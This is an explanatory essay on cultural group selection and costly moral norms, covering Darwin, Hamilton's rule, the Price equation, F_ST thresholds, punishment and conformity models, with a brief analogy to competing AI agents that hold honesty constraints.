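# Cultural group selection and the survival of costly moral norms, from human societies to AI agents

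## What cultural group selection claims and the puzzle it addresses

Cultural group selection is the hypothesis that people keep costly moral norms because groups that enforced such norms outcompeted groups that did not. The groups may be tribes, congregations, firms or nations. On this account, members learn customs from one another, and a group's customs spread when the group grows faster than its neighbours, conquers them or attracts their members, or when the neighbours copy it.

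The hypothesis addresses the old puzzle of why people in large societies of strangers pay taxes, honour contracts and testify truthfully, at least much of the time. Someone who lies or shirks and gets away with it does better than an honest neighbour, because the cheat benefits from the group's honesty without making the sacrifices it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Altruism* illustrates this with a two-player game. Partners who help each other score 11 each, and two selfish partners score 5 each. When a helper meets a selfish partner, the helper scores 0 and the selfish partner scores 20. If people pair off at random and half of them are helpers, a helper averages 5.5 and a selfish player 12.5. Selfish players also average more than helpers at every other mixture, so if high scorers leave more offspring or more imitators, helping disappears and everyone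 ends up with 5.

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares and whose violation draws disapproval or punishment, such as waiting your turn in a queue. A costly prosocial norm, such as declaring cash income to the tax office, benefits others but leaves the person who keeps it worse off than a member who breaks it unpunished. A free rider takes a share of a common benefit without contributing to it, like a plumber who hides his cash income but still drives on the public roads.

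The fourth term, "constraint-holding value", refers to a value that forbids certain acts, such as lying or killing, whatever they would gain. A used-car dealer with such a value will not conceal a fault even from a buyer who could never discover it. She loses money on every sale where a rival would have kept quiet. The plumber might keep the tax norm only while the likely fine exceeds the tax, but the dealer would disclose the fault however much money she lost.

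Family feeling and the expectation of returned favours explain some of this good conduct, but Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) argue in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* that they leave much of it unexplained. In some societies cooperation stops at the hamlet or the extended family, while modern states organise it among millions. Even in the same environment, one group may work together only when it fights or fishes, while its neighbours down the river do so only to build houses and hold rituals. Most of the growth in the scale of cooperation took place within the last 12,000 years. Kinship and repeated dealings exist everywhere, so they cannot easily explain these differences.

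### From Darwin's tribes to learned norms

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874) that natural selection within a tribe could hardly increase the number of people willing to die for others. A man who would die sooner than turn traitor "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and the bravest men would on average die in larger numbers than other men. But he thought competition between tribes could increase the number of such people, because a tribe with many members who put the good of all before their own lives would defeat most of its rivals, "and this would be natural selection".

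That famous passage can obscure Darwin's other explanations. He asked how a tribe came to have many such members in the first place, and explained it partly by reciprocity (people learn that help brings help in return) but more by praise and blame. A man who risked his life for glory might do his tribe more good by inspiring others to imitate him than by having children who inherited his character. Darwin also noticed that victorious tribes often absorb the defeated. He did not cleanly separate learned custom from biological inheritance, since he believed that habits followed over many generations probably become hereditary.

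Many biologists of the mid-twentieth century assumed that natural selection produces whatever benefits the group or the species, often without noticing that selection among individuals does not guarantee this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Williams and John Maynard Smith ended this assumption in the 1960s. They argued that a free rider, such as a single selfish mutant in a group of altruists, will outbreed the rest. Because individuals reproduce much faster than groups split or die out, selfishness will usually take over before selection between groups can act. Richard Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within".

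Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, made a similar complaint about slowness against a model by J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane had imagined a population split into tribes so small that one altruistic mutant made up a noticeable fraction of its tribe, and had shown that altruism could at first increase. Hamilton replied that the increase could not last. Altruists become a smaller share of every tribe from the start, so their total number must eventually fall too, unless the tribes periodically reshuffle in a way that concentrates the altruists again.

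His alternative was kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the relative's gain exceeds the helper's loss by a factor of more than 1/r, where r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so an animal following the rule would die only to save more than two of them. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, generalised the idea as inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own reproduction, minus whatever its neighbours contributed to it, plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness. The required gain grows without limit as r approaches zero, and between strangers r is close to zero. The theory that displaced group selection therefore worked well for bees and birds, but it didn't explain why people pay their taxes honestly when most of the benefit goes to strangers.

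Group selection returned in the 1990s as multilevel selection, an accounting method that separates selection among individuals within groups from selection among groups. Most theorists regard it as mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's approach in most or all cases, though some dispute this. Either way, the spread of helping depends on whether the people who receive help are themselves helpers more often than chance would predict. Kinship is one way this can happen.

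Culture can also maintain differences between groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed this idea in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, where one chapter links cooperation to conformist transmission, the tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than random copying would. If newcomers and children conform, cooperative groups can stay cooperative and selfish groups selfish, even without kinship. Competition between groups can then act on that difference.

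### What the process requires

Cultural group selection requires that groups differ in their norms, that members pass those norms on through learning, and that the differences affect how well groups do.

Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Suppose the families of one village share more than those of the next because they farm with irrigation, which takes many hands. If they would stop sharing on moving to dry land, the villages differ, but the difference is not passed on by learning, so rivalry between them will not spread a norm. By contrast, a rule about which foot to put first over a threshold might pass faithfully from parent to child for centuries without ever helping or hurting the group.

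Migration threatens the first condition, and here genes and culture part company. The standard genetic model is Sewall Wright's. Let p be the frequency of a trait in one group, p̄ its average across all groups, and m the fraction of each group that arrives from elsewhere in a generation. The new frequency is

p′ = (1 − m)p + m p̄

so every generation the gap between a group and the average shrinks by the fraction m. Take five groups of equal size, one in which everybody carries the trait and four in which nobody does. The average is 20%. If a tenth of each group migrates, the first group falls to 92% after one generation and to about 48% after ten. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, ran this model from a start at which the groups had nothing in common. The differences vanished within 30 generations at 10% migration, and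 within 300 even at 1%.

Unlike their genes, migrants' habits can change, and their children's usually do. In one study Mesoudi reviews, second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved about halfway from their parents' level of collectivism towards that of non-migrants. In another, which followed four generations of migrants in the United States, 23 of 26 attitudes had shifted by at least half by the fourth generation. To see how much adjustment is needed to keep groups distinct, Mesoudi added conformity to Wright's model. Its strength runs from 0, where people copy at random, to 1, where they always adopt the most common trait among the people they observe. With 10% migration and five people to observe, a strength of 0.2 kept about 35% of all variation between groups rather than within them. In surveys of attitudes across countries, the figure is closer to 8%, which is more than ten times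 the genetic figure.

So modest conformity would be enough to preserve differences between groups, if migrants and their children do conform. Mesoudi acknowledges that nobody had studied how individual migrants pick up local ways, and he chose conformity as the most plausible candidate. But at 30% migration, with only three people to learn from, no strength of conformity preserved any difference. One of the migrant studies also found that family and moral values shifted less than attitudes to trust, which is more awkward for a theory of moral norms.

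Culture is also better suited than genes to group selection. When a victorious group absorbs a defeated one, the losers' genes survive in the enlarged population and dilute whatever genetic difference there was between the groups. But the losers can adopt the winners' norms, so their own norms can disappear even if most of them survive.

### Three versions, and whether anyone makes a sacrifice

The theory's supporters give different answers to the question of what stops free riders from taking over inside the group. A 2020 review by Daniel Smith sorts their answers into three versions of the theory. The versions differ on whether people who keep costly norms are sacrificing anything, which depends on what counts as a sacrifice.

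Suppose four neighbours share a drainage ditch, and one of them spends a day's labour, worth 1 unit, clearing it. If the clearing is worth 8 units in total, each neighbour receives 2. The worker's net gain is 1, so she is better off than if she had stayed at home, but she gains less than the other three. If the clearing is worth only 2 units in total, each neighbour receives half a unit, and the worker loses half a unit overall.

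Researchers who work with kin selection call only the second case altruism, because the helper suffers a net loss over her lifetime only in that case. Multilevel theorists call the first case weak altruism and the second strong altruism, because the helper does worse than the rest of her group in both. Weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, but strong altruism can spread only if helpers are grouped with other helpers more often than they would be by chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* makes the same distinction between absolute and relative losses of fitness. Experimenters commonly use a third sense, in which an act is altruistic if it leaves the helper worse off in the short term, even if a good reputation later makes up for the loss. Much of the disagreement over whether humans are altruistic comes from using the word in these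 different senses. The definition of a costly prosocial norm given above is relative, so a person who keeps the norm may or may not suffer a net loss.

The first of the three versions rests on blind social learning, in which people copy the majority or the prestigious without checking whether doing so benefits them. Boyd and Richerson illustrate this with two groups linked by migration, a religious one whose members help each other and a non-religious one whose members do not. Free riders inside the religious group always do better than believers, but conformity keeps most members believing, and the religious group outcompetes its neighbour. Believers make a real sacrifice on either biological definition, since each would do better by lapsing. Smith calls this version maladaptive because it depends on a learning habit that goes wrong.

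This version also has the weakest support. In economic games where players can see what others do and earn, they tend to copy whoever earns most. The top earners are usually the most selfish players, so cooperation falls. Defenders can answer that copying the majority serves people well in most of life, and that the burden of maintaining a finer rule, such as conforming about food but not about cooperation, might outweigh its benefits. That is possible, but people appear to use quite fine-grained rules about whom to copy and when, and Smith concluded that blind copying is unlikely to explain large-scale cooperation.

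In the second version, which Smith calls normative, the group punishes those who break the norm. Once being punished is worse than complying, keeping the norm is in each member's interest and is no longer a sacrifice under either biological definition. Boyd had moved to this position by 2017, writing that the theory predicts norms that benefit the group and are maintained by self-interest, and does not predict that people will be altruists. Others, including Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, regard the punishing itself as a sacrifice.

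This version needs competition between groups because punishment can hold almost any behaviour in place, useful or not. Henrich and Muthukrishna list foot-binding among the customs that such pressure has sustained, along with eating dead relatives, which spread a fatal brain disease. Competition is supposed to explain why so many groups have settled on honesty and mutual aid instead.

The third version leaves the mechanism open, requiring only that groups differ and that some of their practices spread more than others. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* uses a definition of this kind. For example, a radio antenna on a boat may spread because crews from neighbouring harbours see it and copy it, while a good bookkeeping system, which outsiders cannot see, may spread only because the groups that have one last longer. Other work of this kind concerns costly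 institutions that persist because societies without them lose wars. People who uphold such an institution do worse than shirkers in their own society, though perhaps better than they would if it collapsed, so their sacrifice is relative.

Under the first two versions, a norm is stable within the group and would survive a long peace. Under the third, a costly practice may persist only because of rivalry between groups, and it should decay when that rivalry ends.

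Smith doubted that any of this is necessary for much of the cooperation we see. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their fish stocks. Over about a decade of trial and error, they worked out a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect, without copying anyone or being defeated by a rival village. The case shows that groups can reach a good norm by talking and experimenting, with self-interest as the motive. Supporters of cultural group selection can still hold that competition between groups decides which of many such local arrangements spread.

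The same questions arise for artificial intelligence once AI agents compete with one another for tasks, customers or resources. An agent that refuses to deceive anyone, whatever the gain, repeatedly forgoes benefits that a less scrupulous rival takes. Unlike fishermen, who can renegotiate a rule when it becomes too burdensome, an agent bound by an absolute prohibition cannot adjust it. A constraint that continually disadvantages its holder will last under competition only if something keeps offsetting the disadvantage, whether that is punishment of the rival or the success of the agent's group.

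## When selection between groups outweighs selection within them

Whether a costly norm can spread among competing groups depends on how much following it disadvantages a member, how much it benefits the group, and how much the groups differ in following it.

Suppose each member of a group either keeps a norm or breaks it. A member who keeps it, a contributor, pays c and adds b to a common benefit, which all members share equally, free riders included. If a fraction p_j of group j contributes, every member of that group receives b p_j, and member i of the group ends up with

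w_ij = w₀ + b p_j − c x_ij

Here w₀ is a baseline payoff everyone gets, and x_ij is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free rider. We also assume that people pass on their behaviour to children or imitators in proportion to their payoffs.

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that splits any such change into a part that happens between groups and a part that happens within them:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w_j, p_j) + E[Cov_j(w_ij, x_ij)]

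On the left, Δp̄ is the change in the overall share of contributors over one generation, and w̄ is the average payoff. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The first term on the right is therefore positive if groups with more contributors have higher average payoffs. The second is positive if contributors earn more than other members of their own group, averaged over all groups. (The full equation has a further term for errors in copying, which is zero here.)

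A group's average payoff is w₀ + (b − c)p_j, so the first term equals (b − c)V_B, where V_B is the variance between groups. Inside any group a contributor earns exactly c less than a free rider, so the second term equals −cV_W, where V_W is the average variance within groups. Together they give

w̄ Δp̄ = (b − c)V_B − cV_W

The two variances add up to the total variance, V_T, so the right-hand side is the same as bV_B − cV_T. It is positive when V_B/V_T is greater than c/b. The ratio V_B/V_T is known as F_ST, and it is the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same proportion of contributors, and 1 when each group consists entirely of contributors or entirely of free riders. So the norm spreads if

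F_ST > c/b

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson et al., 2016), a long survey of the evidence for the theory, gives the condition differently: the group benefit divided by the individual cost must exceed (1 − F_ST)/F_ST. The two versions agree if "group benefit" means the net effect on the group's average payoff, b − c. Adding 1 to both sides of (b − c)/c > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST gives b/c > 1/F_ST. Using the gross benefit b in the survey's formula makes the threshold too low by 1. This hardly matters when F_ST is 0.01, where the threshold falls from 100 to 99, but it halves the threshold from 2 to 1 when F_ST is 0.5.

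Group size does not appear in the condition, but it affects F_ST. When groups of n people form at random, some get more contributors than others by chance, and F_ST is about 1/n. The norm then spreads if b/n is greater than c, so a contributor's own share of the benefit must exceed what she gives up. For the four neighbours with the drainage ditch, F_ST would be about a quarter, so a day's clearing would have to be worth more than 4 units in total. The habit of clearing spreads at 8 units (weak altruism) and dies out at 2 units (strong altruism). In randomly formed towns of 10,000 people, F_ST would be 0.0001 and a contributor would have to produce more than 10,000 times what she gave up, so something other than chance has to keep large groups different from one another.

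### A worked example

Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In one, 80% contribute, and in the other, 20% do. The baseline payoff is 10, b is 5 and c is 1.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Payoff of a contributor | 13 | 10 | |
| Payoff of a free rider | 14 | 11 | |
| Total payoff of the group | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
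| Contributors in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The contributors' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the first group, where most of them live, earns more and so supplies 55% of the next generation. In the Price equation, the difference between the groups adds 3 percentage points to the contributors' share, and the free riders' advantage within the groups subtracts 1.3. F_ST is 0.36, well above the required 0.2.

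If the norm stays the same but contributors are spread more evenly, so that the groups start with 60% and 40% contributors, F_ST is only 0.04. The gain between groups then shrinks to a third of a percentage point, the loss within them grows to 2 points, and contributors fall from 50% to 48.3%.

The gain in the first case is also temporary. If the two groups keep growing side by side with no migration between them, the contributors' share climbs to about 59% over eight generations, then falls below its initial 50% by the eighteenth. By the eighth generation, the faster-growing group holds more than four fifths of the population, so most of the remaining variation is within that group, where free riders do better. F_ST has by then dropped to 0.19, just under the threshold. Hamilton predicted this decline for Haldane's tribes.

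For the gain to continue, something has to keep making the groups different. Conformity and punishment could do this, but competition between groups works against them. Richerson and colleagues point out that groups become more alike whether a successful norm spreads by conquest, imitation or migration. How much groups differ at any time depends on the balance between competition and the processes that keep them different.

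In a commentary printed with the article, Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila argue that the theory predicts that regions will become culturally uniform, and that this has not happened in northern Ghana or in Oaxaca, Mexico. Ethnic groups there have lived side by side for a long time and kept their identities, though some have higher status and welfare than others. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory requires lasting differences between groups. But it suggests that a group can be visibly more successful than its neighbours for a long time without its customs replacing theirs.

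### How much neighbouring groups differ

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which records people's answers to the same questions about beliefs and attitudes in many countries. Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, gives the median (1 − F_ST)/F_ST as 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes, which correspond to F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.003. At these values, a contributor would have to produce about 15 times what she gave up for a learned norm to spread, and more than 300 times for a genetic trait to spread.

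The genetic figure may be too low for the distant past. Ancient populations were much smaller, so chance would have made neighbouring groups more genetically different. Samuel Bowles, who argued that group selection on genes could have favoured altruism in early humans, used a baseline of 0.076, which would put the required ratio at only 13. Bell and his co-authors doubted that data from living populations support a figure that high, but acknowledged that nobody knows how people were distributed during the last ice age. The comparison is therefore stronger for recent history than for the period in which human nature evolved.

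Richerson and colleagues later calculated F_ST for 29 pairs or sets of groups, using opinion polls from the United States, Britain and several Muslim countries. The median value was 0.065, almost the same as the figure for neighbouring countries, but the values varied very widely.

| Groups and subject | F_ST | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, genes (median) | 0.003 | 312 |
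| Democrats and Republicans in Georgia, on US spending against AIDS in Africa | 0.008 | 125 |
| Californians born in the US and abroad, on public funds | 0.027 | 37 |
| Neighbouring countries, World Values Survey (median) | 0.066 | 15 |
| Very liberal and very conservative Californians, on the environment | 0.277 | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia and Lebanon, on the clergy's role in politics | 0.612 | 1.6 |

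Some of the high values depend heavily on which groups are compared. The Californian figure of 0.277 leaves out everyone with moderate views. Between people who call themselves somewhat liberal and those who call themselves somewhat conservative, F_ST on the same subject is 0.098. Ethnic groups within a country usually differ even less. Only one or two per cent of the variation in their answers to the World Values Survey lies between groups, so a norm's benefit would have to be 50 to 100 times its cost for selection between groups to outweigh selection within them.

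Even a ratio of 15 is hard to reach. If a plumber declares £1 of tax that he could have hidden, his country would have to gain more than £15 from it, and few public services are that productive. A sentry who gives up a night's sleep and saves the village might reach that ratio. But for a norm like honest taxpaying, the differences between countries are probably too small unless something also reduces c, as penalties for evasion do. If penalties cut the net cost of honesty to 10p in the pound, the required benefit falls to about £1.50.

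The polls measure only one side of the inequality. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the costs and benefits of real norms have yet to be estimated, and that no large body of studies has measured the strength of the process. Their claim that the differences between groups leave wide scope for group selection is therefore about what is possible, and does not show that any particular norm satisfies the inequality.

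### Whether the differences are costly and learned

The F_ST in the condition is that of the costly behaviour itself, but most published figures are for opinions. People can tell an interviewer that the clergy should stay out of politics without sacrificing anything. Opinions may differ between countries more or less than behaviour does. For example, two countries may both condemn tax evasion in surveys but differ greatly in how much of it occurs.

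The commentary *Human evolutionary history and contemporary evolutionary theory provide insight* (2016) objects that the survey misapplies F_ST. Genetic F_ST counts variants of a gene, which are separate physical things, whereas answers to a questionnaire depend on context and language, so the commentary doubts that a cultural F_ST measures the same thing. The objection has some force for comparisons across languages, where differences in answers may partly be differences in translation, but less against the algebra, which only needs a behaviour that can vary and that people pass on. Also, if customs change gradually with distance, two samples taken far apart will have a high F_ST even though no distinct groups exist to compete.

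Economic games come closer to measuring costly behaviour because players give up real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to have a stingy divider fined. Joseph Henrich and a large group of anthropologists and economists ran these games in small-scale societies around the world and found that behaviour differed widely between societies, which they attributed partly to local norms.

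Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, challenged this interpretation. They ran games in several communities of a single small-scale society and found that about 4% of the variation lay between communities. They considered this comparable to the 12% that Henrich's team found between societies in ultimatum offers. If communities that share a culture differ about as much as whole societies do, local circumstances such as population size might explain both sets of differences. Selection between groups could then have little effect on those differences, as with the sharing that came from irrigation.

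Henrich, Boyd, McElreath and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, replied that 4% is not equivalent to 12%. In their own later data, 10% to 38% of the variation lay between field sites, and 1.8% to 4.5% lay between communities within a site. They added that none of the dozens of demographic and ecological variables Lamba and Mace had tried predicted behaviour consistently across their games. In a longer version of the reply, they accepted that communities within one society can differ a great deal, and said their own earlier work had shown this.

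The reply answers the narrow claim, since differences between societies were larger on every measure, though how much larger depends on the behaviour. For the lowest offer people would accept in the ultimatum game, the share of variation between sites was 16 times the share between communities (29.5% against 1.8%). For gifts in the dictator game, it was little more than twice as large (10.5% against 4.5%). Societies seem to differ more in what treatment people will refuse to accept than in how generous people are when nobody can object.

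The figures also pose a problem for cultural group selection that neither side was debating. Most of the field sites are too far apart to compete, whereas communities within a site may well do so. At an F_ST of 0.018 to 0.045, a norm would have to yield 22 to 56 times its cost. The games also may not reflect how people behave in daily life. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, earlier studies in small-scale societies found little correspondence between anonymous games and real cooperation.

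Other evidence on whether such differences are learned is mixed. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran the dictator game in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne that differed mainly in their level of deprivation. Residents of the affluent one gave away close to half the money on average, and residents of the deprived one close to a tenth. Either poverty itself or different local norms could produce a gap of that size, and a comparison of two neighbourhoods cannot separate the two explanations. The cause of the high homicide rate in the American South is also disputed. Many writers have attributed it to an inherited culture of honour, but Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp, in another commentary on the Richerson article, cite research in which present-day income inequality accounts for the whole difference between South and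 North.

On the other side, Richerson and colleagues describe ultimatum games in a Tanzanian village shared by two ethnic groups, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe. The Sukuma's average offer was one of the highest ever measured, while the Pimbwe made quite low offers. The village's climate and size cannot explain the gap, since both groups live there, but the Sukuma are expanding settlers who keep livestock and may differ from the Pimbwe in wealth. The same article reports a study of 47 customs in 277 African societies. Family and kinship customs closely followed descent from a common ancestral society. Vegetation, a proxy for the local environment, had a medium to low effect on them and a larger effect on economic customs.

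Measured F_ST is probably an upper limit on the variation that selection between groups can act on, because it includes differences from any source and such selection can act only on learned ones. If half of a measured F_ST of 0.066 came from poverty or climate, the required ratio of between-group to within-group selection would double to about 30.

### When the payoff depends on what others do

The derivation assumed that keeping the norm costs the same, and adds the same benefit, however many other people keep it. Many social rules do not work that way. Jumping a queue brings angry looks where people rarely do it, and is just how one gets served where everybody does. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, asked what happens to the F_ST condition in such cases. (Bell is the same anthropologist who led the 2009 comparison of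 cultures and genes.)

In their model people follow one of two practices, A or B. Let α be the rate at which an A-follower's payoff rises as A becomes more common in her group, and β the corresponding rate for a B-follower. When F_ST goes up, A-followers find themselves among more of their own kind, and B-followers among fewer A-followers. If a fraction p̄ of the whole population follows A, each unit of F_ST changes A's advantage by

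α(1 − p̄) + βp̄

In the simple model α and β both equal b, so more difference between groups (a higher F_ST) always helps the norm. The same holds whenever both A-followers and B-followers gain from having more A-followers around. But if B-followers are worse off among A-followers, β is negative, and a higher F_ST can hurt the norm.

Suppose traders are switching from an old system of weights to a better one. Two traders who both use the new weights earn 3 each, two who both use the old ones earn 2 each, and traders whose weights do not match earn nothing. When only 20% have switched and traders mix freely, users of the new weights average 0.6 and users of the old 1.6, so the new system declines. At an F_ST of 0.5 both average 1.8, and with any more separation the new system would grow. Separation helps the new system until 60% of traders have switched, then holds it back. When 80% have switched,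 users of the new weights average 2.4 and users of the old 0.4 with free mixing. At an F_ST of 0.5 the averages are 2.7 and 1.2, a smaller lead, because the remaining users of the old weights now mostly trade with each other.

A similar reversal occurs where people gain from doing different things. A whale hunt at Lamalera, in Indonesia, needs a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail, as well as a sailmaker and a blacksmith on shore. Sorting people into groups whose members all practise the same trade makes everybody worse off.

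A large cultural distance between two populations is therefore not enough to show that group selection can have much effect, which also depends on the kind of practice. Rules about marriage or religious law, which are prominent in the surveys, may be more like weights and measures than like paying taxes. Honesty and fair sharing are probably closer to the original model, since even a cheat is better off among honest people, and Beheim and Bell agree that a higher F_ST helps group selection for norms like these. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew found that Kenyan herders cooperate more readily with culturally similar groups, which Beheim and Bell cite as consistent with this.

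Practices whose payoff depends on what others do are also central to the long dispute over whether group selection is anything more than kin selection. The condition F_ST > c/b is Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of relatedness, and Hamilton later derived it in this form. Stuart West and colleagues hold that the two theories describe one process in different ways, so that group selection explains nothing that kin selection cannot. Matthijs van Veelen agrees about simple cases like the one above, but argues that when one person's contribution makes a difference only if enough others contribute too, no fixed values of b and c make Hamilton's rule correct in every case. Defenders of equivalence reply that one can always calculate average costs and benefits that make the rule hold. Their critics object that these averages change with the make-up of the population, and so no longer describe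 the costs and benefits of the act itself. The dispute does not affect whether real groups differ enough to meet the condition, or whether people learn those differences.

Barclay and Krupp's commentary makes a more practical objection, that satisfying the inequality does not show what caused a group to succeed. A herd of fast deer will outlast a herd of slow deer, and a biologist could record this as the success of a fast herd, but each deer escaped because of its own speed. They allow for group selection only where a person's fate depends directly on the group's, as when a battleship sinks with everyone on board, and they think such cases are rare among humans. This may be too strict. When people share a benefit such as a sea wall or an honest court, each person gains from the proportion of contributors in the group, whether or not he contributes. The deer share no such benefit. But Barclay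 and Krupp are right that each norm needs its own evidence that it helped the group and that people acquired it by learning.

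## How groups keep a costly norm in force

A penalty for breaking a norm lowers the net cost of keeping it, and a large enough penalty turns that cost into a saving. Suppose the plumber could hide £200 of tax, with a one-in-ten chance that the tax office would find out. If discovery would cost him £1,500 in back tax and fines, he expects to lose £150 by cheating, so cheating still pays. If it would cost £2,500, he expects to lose £250 and does better to declare the money. Compliance is the cheaper option when

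chance of detection × penalty > cost of complying

In a village without a tax office, the penalty comes from the neighbours. Suppose that keeping the norm costs a member c, that a share q of the n members punish every violation, and that each of them inflicts a loss of s on the violator. Leaving mistakes aside, compliance pays if

nqs > c

With 50 members, c = 10 and s = 1, more than ten people have to punish to deter a violator. If only five do, he loses 5 units to save 10 and carries on, but if all 50 do, he loses 50. A small change in the number of punishers can therefore decide whether most of a group complies or violates. Neighbouring villages with similar people may end up with very different levels of compliance, which is the kind of difference that competition between groups needs.

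The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If nobody can discover a lie, no penalty can deter it. Enforcement alone therefore gives a used-car dealer no reason to disclose faults that her buyers could never find.

### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing people takes time and can start a fight. A second-order free rider is someone who cooperates but leaves it to others to punish free riders, like a villager who never steals but ignores thefts by others. He enjoys the same order as his neighbours and avoids the quarrels. If people copy whoever does best, punishers become rarer, and the norm they enforce disappears too.

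Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, considered a "moralistic" strategy, whose followers keep the norm and punish both violators and anyone who fails to punish. If the penalties are large enough, this strategy can persist once it is common. They also found that some people will punish out of self-interest if one person gains more from everyone's cooperation than they lose by coercing all the others. But such punishers remain a modest share of the group, because others can leave the punishing to them.

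Punishing non-punishers raises the question of who punishes those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, thought an infinite series of punishers logically sound but unrealistic. They replaced it with a weak tendency to conform. In their model people partly copy high earners and partly copy the majority. If a share p of the group follows a practice, that share changes by

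Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)]

D is how much more the practice earns than its alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. α is the weight people give to what the majority does, as opposed to earnings. When nearly everybody follows the practice, 2p − 1 is close to 1, so a practice that earns less than its alternative survives only if α is large enough to outweigh the difference.

Without punishment, D is −1, and cooperation requires α to exceed one half. Henrich and Boyd considered such a high value very unlikely, since people who conformed so strongly would never adopt a new practice, however useful.

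Punishing requires far less conformity. Suppose everyone in the village of 50 means to comply, but each person slips once in a hundred rounds, so there is one violation every two rounds. If a punisher loses 0.5 units each time he punishes a violation, he loses about 0.25 units a round compared with a neighbour who looks away. The largest possible gap at this stage is about 50 units, the amount he would lose if all the others punished him for looking away. Dividing the loss by this gap gives a D of about −0.005, so α, the weight on conformity, only has to exceed 0.005. Even if his loss were measured against the 10 units people lose by keeping the norm, α would only have to be about 0.024.

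The required weight on conformity at least halves with each further stage of punishment in this village, because a stage matters only when people have slipped at all the earlier ones. Some finite number of stages is therefore enough, however weak conformity is. Self-interest sustains punishment at the earlier stages, because anyone who fails to punish at one stage faces punishment at the next. Adding stages helps less in large groups. Among 1,000 people with the same rate of slips, about ten break the norm in every round, so there is always somebody to punish and extra stages barely lower the requirement.

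Conformity can also make up for a penalty that is too small. If the expected penalty is 80% of the cost of complying, a conformity weight of about 0.17 keeps the norm in place. Henrich and Boyd suggest this is one reason Americans pay more tax than fear of the authorities would justify, and one reason people vote.

The experimental evidence for conformity is mixed. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people often agreed with a majority that had plainly misjudged the length of a line, but Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that such experiments confound learning from the majority with not wanting to look odd. They cite later work that found conformity in difficult problems, voting and cooperation dilemmas. But in 2009 Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas looked for a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority and did not find one. The economic games in which players mostly copied the top earner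 are also evidence against conformity.

Such results count less against weak conformity than against strong conformity, because an experiment of ordinary size could not detect a weight of 0.005. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, and other small influences, such as fear of retaliation by a punished man's brothers, might outweigh such a weak tendency.

In a 2003 simulation, Boyd, Richerson, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles left out conformity and relied on competition between groups. Members lost 0.2 units by keeping the norm, however many others kept it, but the loss from punishing rose with the share of violators. When only 2% of members broke the norm, by mistake, a punisher lost 0.004 units, a fiftieth of the loss from keeping the norm. Even weak selection between groups can offset a disadvantage that small.

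One of the simulation's 128 groups began with only punishers, and the rest with only violators. A violator whom the whole group punished lost 0.8 units. In each generation, paired groups had a 1.5% chance of fighting, and the group with fewer violators was more likely to win and replace the other. Cooperation stayed common in groups of around a hundred with punishment, but only in groups of about ten or fewer without it. However, punishment no longer helped when punishers lost the same amount however few violators there were. That is a serious limitation, because some kinds of enforcement, such as keeping a village watchman, use up resources even when nobody breaks the rules.

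These solutions explain how punishment lasts where it is already common better than they explain how it begins. A lone punisher among 49 violators would lose nearly 25 units without changing anyone's behaviour. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which group members signal that they are willing to punish cheats and go ahead only if enough others signal too, so nobody punishes alone.

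People seem able to learn from their predecessors how to coordinate punishment. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play ten anonymous rounds of a game in which punishment worked better the more players joined in. Each group represented a generation. In one experiment, each group left written advice, which the experimenters read aloud to the next group. In another, some members stayed on to play in the next group. Coordinated punishment of defectors developed over the generations.

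### Why enforcement can sustain bad norms

None of these inequalities includes the norm's benefit to the group. A violator receives that benefit too, so it gives him no reason to comply. Suppose one village requires everyone to spend a day repairing the sea wall, and another requires everyone to spend a day carrying stones up a hill and down again. If the work is equally hard and the penalties are equal, the two rules are equally stable. The words "anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper refer to this result.

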